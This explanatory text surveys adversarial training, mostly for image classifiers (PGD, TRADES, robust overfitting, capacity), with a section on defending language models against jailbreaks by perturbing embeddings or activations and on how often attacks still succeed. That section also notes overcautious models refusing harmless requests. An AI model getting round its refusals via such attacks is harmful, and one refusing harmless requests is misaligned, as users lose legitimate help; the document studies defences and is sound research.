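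The training gradient at the input where an attack stops may contain no information about how to lower the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single ReLU neuron, in which an attack can stop at the input x′ = 0 although the worst input is x′ = 1. The loss max(0, wx′), with w = 2 and x′ between −1 and 1, behaves this way. At x′ = 0, software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to 0, so the gradients with respect to the input and w are both zero. The attack therefore doesn't move, and training doesn't change w. At x′ = 1, the loss is 2 and its slope in w is 1, so training there would lower w.

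Liang and colleagues also measured how many steps an attack needs to reach its highest loss. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The number varied widely between images, and for some even these limits may have been too low. Attacks used in training usually stop after about ten steps. They can still come close to the maximum loss, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge the evidence from Mądry's group that gradient methods often do.

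### Measuring how well PGD has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how far an attack is from finishing, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let x be the original image, x′ the attacked one, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x′. Under an L∞ limit,

c(x′) = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) − (x′ − x) · g

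The quantity c is the further rise in loss that a straight-line approximation at x′ predicts is still available inside the box. For the three-pixel image with g = (2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.04, c is 0.104 at the original image, which is the rise that FGSM predicts. Suppose an attack has moved the pixels by 0.04, −0.04 and 0.01 without changing the gradient. Only the third pixel can move further in the direction that raises the predicted loss, by 0.03, so c = 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003.

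The value is never negative. It is 0 when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel with a non-zero gradient is already at the limit of the box in the direction of its gradient. So it is also 0 at x′ = 0 in the ReLU example, even though the attack has failed completely there. A low value means that following the gradient would not improve the attack further, but the attack may still not have found the maximum.

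The measure c still tracks attack strength on real images. Wang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the adversarial examples into 20 groups by c. The groups with lower c had higher losses and lower accuracy.

Low values of c weren't always useful in training, however. When Wang and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD afterwards, the network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule in which PGD stops working on an image once c falls below a threshold, and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0 over most of the training. With Mądry's wide network design, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.70%, but only from 46.8% to 47.27% under an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss.

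These results complicate the view that training works because it solves the inner problem accurately at each step. Weaker attacks early in training led to a better final network. Danskin's theorem can't explain this because it describes only the slope of the worst-case loss at the current weights.

### What convergence proofs cover

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result for their schedule. Let Φ be the average worst-case loss over the training images, and suppose that every attack reaches a value of c no greater than τ. With a suitable learning rate, the average of ‖∇Φ‖² over T training steps is, in expectation, at most

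4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²τ/μ

Here σ² bounds the variance from using small batches, Δ is how far the initial loss is above the minimum, and L and K are constants that describe how smoothly the loss changes. The constant μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards as the input moves within the box. Quadrupling the number of training steps halves the first term, but the second doesn't shrink with more training because it comes from error in the attacks.

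A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen at a poor solution. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave over each image's box. Such a function has exactly one maximum there, so the assumption rules out ties for the highest loss. This doesn't match the observations of Mądry and colleagues, who found many separate maxima with dips in the loss along the lines between them.

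*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) describes two earlier proofs for non-linear networks. Gao and colleagues (2019) assumed smooth activations and a width that grows exponentially with the number of input values. Zhang and colleagues (2020) covered ReLU networks and needed only polynomial width. Both proofs guarantee a small training error under the attack used in training, but neither addresses whether that attack finds the worst change to the input.

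Mianjy and Arora do analyse the attack, but in a much simpler setting. Their networks have two layers, with leaky ReLU units that output max(αz, z) instead of max(0, z), and training changes only the first layer. A linear boundary must separate the two classes with a margin γ greater than the attacker's L2 limit ν. Training then reaches a low error on new data for any width and any bounded initial weights. Unless the network is linear, this error includes only attacks that fool the network by more than a chosen margin.

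The required number of training steps contains the factor 1/(γ − ν)². With γ = 1, raising ν from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this factor 25 times larger. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data, but say that even this simple case had lacked a proof.

Their attack maximises a "reflected" loss, −ln(1 + eᵐ), instead of the usual ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Both losses rise as the margin falls, so with two classes the same attacks maximise both. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels point in the same direction and differ only in length, so an attack that uses only the gradient's signs would take identical steps under either. Using the reflected loss makes the proof possible, and in their experiments it had no significant effect on the trained networks.

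### When each player responds fully to the other

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a version of the game in which the attacker and defender take turns. The attacker finds the best perturbations against the current classifier, then the defender finds the best classifier for those perturbations. The researchers prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier on a simple statistical model with robust and non-robust features. The players may therefore never reach the game's unique pure Nash equilibrium, which is robust.

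A cycle can arise even with a single weak feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the feature equal 0.1y, and let the attacker shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker changes it to −0.2y. The defender's best response is then a negative weight. The attacker changes the feature to 0.4y, the defender switches back to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats. The stable solution is a weight of 0, with the attacker shifting the feature to 0 so that it no longer predicts the label.

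This stable point lies at a kink like that of |w|, where different attacks give the same loss. Unlike the turn-taking game, PGD training takes one small weight step after each attack instead of fully retraining the classifier. In the example, small steps would make the weight jitter around 0, and shrinking the steps would reduce the jitter. Balcan and colleagues also report experiments in which adversarial training failed to converge. Their model treats features as independent, which they aren't in a deep network, so the theorem gives reason for caution about the method but doesn't predict how image classifiers will behave.

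### Whether the attacker maximises the right quantity

Cevher also co-authored *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), which argues against using the same loss for the attacker and the defender. The defender cares about the error rate, and cross-entropy is a stand-in for it. High cross-entropy doesn't guarantee an error, so an attacker who maximises it may choose a change that causes no error.

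They give an example, shown here for ten classes, with two possible perturbations. The first makes the network assign a probability of 0.11 to the true class, 0.09 to one wrong class, and 0.10 to each of the other eight. The answer is still correct, although the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

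Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the largest difference between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit, which is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. In the example, the difference is ln(0.10/0.11) ≈ −0.10 for the harmless perturbation and ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 for the successful one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image, so the two sides optimise different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest difference, so it runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10.

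The claim that using cross-entropy for both players voids all guarantees of robustness is too strong. The true average worst-case cross-entropy, divided by ln 2, is still an upper bound on the worst-case error rate, so a network would be robust if training could bring that average close to zero. The objection matters when training can't do this, as on CIFAR-10, where the worst-case loss stays high for many images. The attacker may then use up training steps on changes that make the network less certain without making it wrong.

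The new formulation also has a theoretical drawback. Danskin's theorem lets training ignore how the attack depends on the weights because the attack maximises the same loss that training lowers. When the attack and the defender have different objectives, a small shift in the attack can change the defender's loss to first order, so ignoring that dependence is no longer justified in general.

In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints from ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA training had nearly the same accuracy under Auto-PGD, at 44.36% and 44.32%. Later in training, the PGD-trained network lost robust accuracy on test images, which is called robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained network's accuracy barely declined. The choice of loss may therefore affect this late decline more than the highest robust accuracy the network can reach.

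### The loss observed during training

Against all these objections, Mądry and colleagues can point to their training curves, which show the loss on PGD examples falling steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the loss dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate. These drops could mean that training had been jumping back and forth across kinks, since smaller steps would help with that. But smaller steps also reduce the noise from small batches, and ordinary training often shows the same drops.

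The curves show only the loss that PGD found on the training images. As in catastrophic overfitting, the loss under the training attack can fall while the worst-case loss stays high. For example, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under seven-step PGD.

The same network design held up much better against a stronger attack when trained on seven-step PGD, losing only 4.2 points of accuracy when the test attack went from seven steps to 20. Training had thus made the network more resistant even to a stronger attack than the one it was trained on, as one would expect if the worst-case loss had fallen. The corollary can't guarantee that it fell, and a still stronger attack could reveal a higher loss.

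## PGD adversarial training in practice

In code, the min-max objective becomes a short loop that runs once for every batch of training images.

### One batch, step by step

1. Take a batch of images with their labels. For CIFAR-10, crop and flip the images at random, as ordinary training does.
2. Draw a random starting point in the box around each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take k PGD steps. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to the pixels.
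4. Feed the attacked images to the network with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Throw the attacked images away. The next batch faces attacks computed on the new weights.

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an earlier study on ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio left half of each batch of 32 images clean and gave each attacked image a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for each clean image. The attacked half therefore carried only 23% (4.8/20.8) of the total weight in the loss.

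One update of a logistic regression classifier shows how the loop changes the weights. Suppose the input is x = (1, 0.1), the label is +1, both weights are 1, and ε = 0.2. PGD lowers both inputs by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1), and the margin falls from 1.1 to 0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.33 times the attacked input to the weights, which become (1.27, 0.97). Ordinary training would add 0.25 times the clean input and give (1.25, 1.02). The second input helps predict the label on clean data, but the attacker can reverse its sign, so adversarial training lowers its weight while ordinary training raises it.

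For MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255, they used seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a residual network with layers ten times the usual width.

Because of the attack, each weight update takes 41 forward and backward passes on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, compared with one in ordinary training. Over the 205 epochs that Wong and colleagues count for CIFAR-10, adversarial training takes as much computation as 1,640 ordinary epochs.

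### The 2017 results

The wide CIFAR-10 network gave these accuracies under white-box attacks with ε = 8:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

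Results on MNIST were much better. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits and 6.4% of FGSM examples correctly. The PGD-trained network reached 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. An attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy at 94.0%, so it was weaker than PGD on cross-entropy. But the protection depends on the ε used in training, and accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the attacker's ε went a little above 0.3.

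### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network in the table classifies 95.1% of attacked images correctly but only 90.3% of clean ones, even though an attack should never help the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking.

FGSM computes its step from the loss for the true label, so the perturbation it adds depends on that label. The perturbation is also simple and predictable because it comes from a single gradient. A network that sees many such perturbations in training can learn to recognise them and infer the label from them instead of from the object in the picture. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an example built with the true label but misclassifies one built without it.

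They trained one ImageNet network on FGSM and another on a one-step attack that moves towards the least likely class and so never uses the true label. Each faced its own attack in testing:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. When the researchers re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, they found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed.

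Label leaking explains why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. It doesn't by itself explain the 0.0% accuracy under PGD, since a network could use leaked labels and still resist other attacks. For PGD accuracy to fall that low, the network's gradients must also have stopped leading FGSM to harmful points, as in catastrophic overfitting.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples from iterative attacks, but their models gained no robustness and lost a good deal of accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Half a year later, Mądry's group trained robust models this way on smaller images.

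### Attacks computed on another network

Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks on adversarial examples computed on a separately trained network. The table gives accuracy under seven-step PGD for pairs of wide networks that differ only in training. Each column shows results for one attacked network.

| Training of the source network | Ordinary target | FGSM-trained target | PGD-trained target |
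|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 51.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| PGD | 79.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% |

Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network hardly affect the PGD-trained one, which classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly. Examples made on another PGD-trained network lower its accuracy to 64.2%. An attacker without the weights therefore does better by repeating the defender's training, but is still less effective than an attacker with the weights, who lowers accuracy to 50.0% in the same number of steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two separately trained networks are less similar in direction after adversarial training, which would make attacks harder to transfer.

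Oddly, transferred examples reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%, while the white-box attack reduces it only to 4.1%, even though an attacker with the weights should do at least as well. A likely reason is that the network is so confident on some images that their computed gradients round to zero, giving the white-box attack no direction to follow.

On MNIST, no transferred attack brought the PGD-trained network below 95.4%.

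### What the MNIST network learned

The thresholding filters described earlier turn each digit into three copies cut off at different brightness levels. The second layer uses few of its weights because only three of its input channels are nonzero. The output layer's biases differ across the ten digits and are nearly the same in two networks trained from different random weights. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network learns to predict some digits less readily because they are easier to attack.

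They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so these features are only part of what adversarial training does.

Thresholding probably also explains why adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images so little on MNIST. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so a cut-off discards noise and keeps the digit. In a colour photograph, the same operation would destroy much of the information that identifies the object.

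### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, and each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

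Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

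The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ for ε of 2η or more. The argument is short:

1. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.
2. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. A classifier that handles the second kind well must get the first kind wrong.

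With 99% clean accuracy, the classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs. Its robust accuracy is highest if all these errors fall among the 5% of inputs with a wrong strong feature, so that it misclassifies a fifth of them. It then correctly classifies a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature, for a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the same calculation gives 76%.

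More data can't help here, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. The replies give different reasons to doubt that photographs resemble this distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. In MNIST, the smallest distance within the training set is 0.737, more than twice the usual ε of 0.3. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfect for attacks up to r, because an attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training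 methods. The argument does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because its normal distributions overlap.

The existence proof requires knowing every possible image of each class, though, and doesn't show how to learn the classifier from 50,000 examples. It also assumes that the images in the dataset represent the classes well. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered images are evidence against this assumption, since some of them lie within 8/255 of a test image and look to people like another class.

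Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data instead. They show that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose a linear regression has true weights (1, 0, 1) and a single training point (0, 0, 1). Many weight vectors fit this point exactly, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the point (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1, changes the shortest solution to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first weight from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough data, the learner would find the true weights.

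On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for L2 attacks. In their experiments, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but lower clean accuracy when there were more. The two findings can be reconciled by a proof from Min and colleagues (2020), cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, that for weak attackers the gap in clean error first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero.

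*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that the usual robust loss compares the network's output on the altered image with the label probabilities of the original. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a slightly blurred version does with probability 0.7. A network that gives 0.7 for the blurred version is correct, but the robust loss penalises it for not giving 0.9. A network that gives the correct probabilities for every image therefore doesn't minimise this loss.

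Raghunathan and colleagues' own remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels 500,000 extra images from a large web collection, and adversarial training then uses both sets. All robust accuracies here are under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary training, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
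| PGD training, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images cut the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6 when each robust network is compared with an ordinary one trained on the same images. This supports the view that much of the loss comes from too little data, but it does not show whether even more data would remove the rest. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

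### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, however long they are trained. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that PGD-trained networks get worse with longer training. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the test error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

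The same decline appeared on every dataset tested. The table gives robust accuracy under L∞ attacks. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

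The attack used in training still works here, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but the network has fitted the attacked training images too closely. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images.

The remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that did best. This gave 53.1% on the test set with a ResNet-18 network, against 53.3% for the best weights chosen by looking at the test set itself. They compared it with the usual methods against overfitting, each at its best setting:

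| Method | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Adding the extra images was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping, and it still needed early stopping because accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the accuracy curves smoother but lowered peak accuracy. Rice and colleagues say that neither classical statistics nor newer theory fully explains this overfitting.

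Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% is close to what Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training, so it probably came from an overfitted network, and early stopping alone might have added several points. Early stopping might also have produced some of the 12.7 points that PGD training gained from extra images in Raghunathan and colleagues' table. The gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain this way.

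### TRADES

The best-known change to the loss is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For one image it is

L(x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a list of probabilities q is from another list p. It is the sum over classes of p ln(p/q), and it is zero when the lists agree. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output within the box, whether or not the output was right, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

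Suppose that, in a two-class problem, network A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, while network B gives it 0.6 on both. PGD training computes the loss only on the attacked image, so both networks have a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Under TRADES with β = 6, B's loss is still 0.51 because its output doesn't change. A's clean loss is 0.105 and its divergence is 0.226, so its total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 ≈ 1.46. A large β therefore favours networks whose outputs change little under attack over those that are more confident on clean images. With β = 1, A's total is 0.33, which is lower than B's.

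The attack needs a random start here. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so its gradient is also zero, and BIM, which starts there, would never move.

In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, under ten-step PGD, TRADES improved on PGD training in both columns:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% |
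| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the β = 6 network's robust accuracy to 52.3% but did not make the PGD-trained network more robust.

Rice and colleagues give reason to doubt that the TRADES loss itself explains the method's reported gains. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, using weights saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% when they used the same network design and selected the best weights in the same way. TRADES still has a direct setting for how much clean accuracy to give up, which PGD training lacks.

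Other methods change how training weights or selects examples. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes friendly adversarial training as using minimally adversarial examples instead of those with the highest loss, to lose less clean accuracy.

### Changing how the weights move

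Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After every update, the copy's weights become 0.995 times their previous values plus 0.005 times the current weights, so the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 updates. The attack and the training step use the current weights, and testing uses the copy. Averaging smooths out the jumps between updates and needs no extra passes through the network.

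Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the images. Once PGD has found the attacked images, the method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, limiting each layer's move in proportion to the size of its weights. It computes the training gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies the gradient to them. Training then favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss, and these tend to do better on new images.

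Wu, Xia and Wang tested this in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. It raised accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%, removing most of the robust overfitting.

### Synthetic images

Extra images help, but a suitable collection doesn't always exist. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated the images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. They trained with millions of generated images of each class, mixed with the originals in every batch. The diffusion model had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They also used the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

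Their largest network reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the stricter test, with ε = 8/255. The best earlier robust accuracy without outside images was 4.58 points lower.

Training on generated images works even though the generator has seen only the 50,000 images that the classifier already had. Those images don't determine a robust classifier, and a network can memorise attacked versions of them. Millions of plausible variations are much harder to memorise, and they fill gaps between the originals that the classifier doesn't learn to fill by itself.

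### A strong recipe in 2025–2026

The strongest recipes still use the 2017 training loop almost unchanged, and most of the improvement has come from the other parts of the recipe. For CIFAR-10, a strong recipe uses about ten PGD steps per batch, the TRADES loss, tens of millions of images or more from a diffusion model, weight averaging, a large residual network with smooth activations, and held-out images to choose the final weights. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this pattern to train a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is close to 94%, so adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy by perhaps two points, compared with eight in 2017.

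Few users have the computing resources for this. Someone with one graphics card and no generated images would do better with a ResNet-18, ten-step PGD or TRADES, weight averaging or weight perturbation, and early stopping. They could expect a little over 50% accuracy under PGD attack.

### Language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't add 0.01 to a token, so PGD doesn't apply to the text directly. But the model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of real numbers, and PGD can change those numbers.

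Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, rather than the pixels of an image. The inner loop changes the embeddings, within a small ball, to make a harmful answer more likely. The outer step changes the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that attack. A model could meet this objective by refusing everything, so the loss usually includes a term for ordinary conversations, which has the same role as the clean term in TRADES.

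Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) developed this version in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Its main advantage is that it takes less compute, because a step on the embeddings needs one gradient, while a search over real tokens has to try many replacements at every step.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations between the model's inner layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) chose perturbations to elicit particular harmful answers. Compared with a method that trains on attacks made of real tokens, they report better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) with orders of magnitude less computation.

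The perturbation set suits language less well than images. A ball around the embeddings contains many points that no text can produce. It also leaves out most real jailbreaks, which rewrite the request or add whole sentences. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem would therefore not guarantee robustness to those jailbreaks, which has to come from generalisation.

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found in *MixAT* that this generalisation is incomplete. When they ran a range of attacks on models trained with earlier defences, at least one attack succeeded on more than 50% of harmful requests. Their method first rewrites the request in real words and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewrite, which places the ball around something closer to an actual jailbreak. This brought the rate below 20% with similar training compute, and they report a better balance between robustness and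 usefulness than earlier methods. That balance depends on how usefulness is tested. An overcautious model can keep its score on multiple-choice exams, where refusing is rarely an option, and still turn away harmless requests that sound dangerous.

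## Network capacity and robustness

PGD training can only produce a robust classifier if the network is able to represent one. Mądry and colleagues concluded from their experiments that this takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does. Researchers usually measure this capacity by a network's width or its number of parameters. The statement that capacity helps robustness can mean any of four things:

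- Without adversarial training, a larger network resists attacks better.
- Below some size, a network can't fit attacked images at all.
- With adversarial training, a larger network reaches a lower loss on attacked training images.
- With adversarial training, a larger network classifies more attacked test images correctly.

A network that memorises the attacked training images has a very low training loss but may still misclassify attacked test images, as happens in robust overfitting.

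### Wider and deeper networks on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by scaling the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They trained each version twice, once normally and once with one-step attacks towards the least likely class. Clean accuracy rose with width, so they measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 60% accuracy under attack scores 0.75.

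With ordinary training, the ratio was highest at a middle width. With adversarial training, the ratio for one-step attacks kept rising with width and came close to 1 in the widest network. For iterative attacks, it also generally rose with width, but no network came near 1.

They also made the network deeper by adding two blocks of layers. The attack in this table is the one-step attack used in training:

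| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper version | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| Deeper version | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The deeper network was up to 1.9 points more accurate under attack and lost slightly less clean accuracy. But an iterative attack towards the least likely class cut the adversarially trained Inception v3's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16. So the ImageNet results mainly show that larger networks learn to resist one-step attacks better.

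### Doubling a small MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues ran the experiment with PGD training. On MNIST they began with a tiny network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then doubled all three numbers four times. Most of the weights connect the second convolutional layer to the fully connected one. Pooling shrinks the 28 × 28 image to 7 × 7 before the fully connected layer, so the smallest network has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 = 12,544 of these weights, and each doubling quadruples that number.

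| Scale | Filters | Fully connected units | Weights into the fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 802,816 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |

Under PGD training with ε = 0.3, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) use this experiment as a test case in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They read the published plot as showing a jump from roughly 10% to roughly 90% robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters (scale 4). Accuracy then rose slowly to about 95% at the largest size.

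PGD training can produce a useless classifier because that classifier can have a lower training loss than one that is accurate on clean images. Suppose a small network gives the true digit a probability of 0.99 on a clean image, but an attack can lower this to 0.01. Its loss on the attacked image is 4.6. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a loss of 2.3 under any attack. PGD training uses only attacked images, so the second network has the lower training loss.

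The experiment leaves open whether a small network could be robust, since suitable weights might exist that training failed to find. There is some reason to suspect this, because the trained network at scale 16 used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and the network at scale 2 has 4, enough for the same thresholds. Extra filters may help mainly during training, by giving it more chances to find useful ones.

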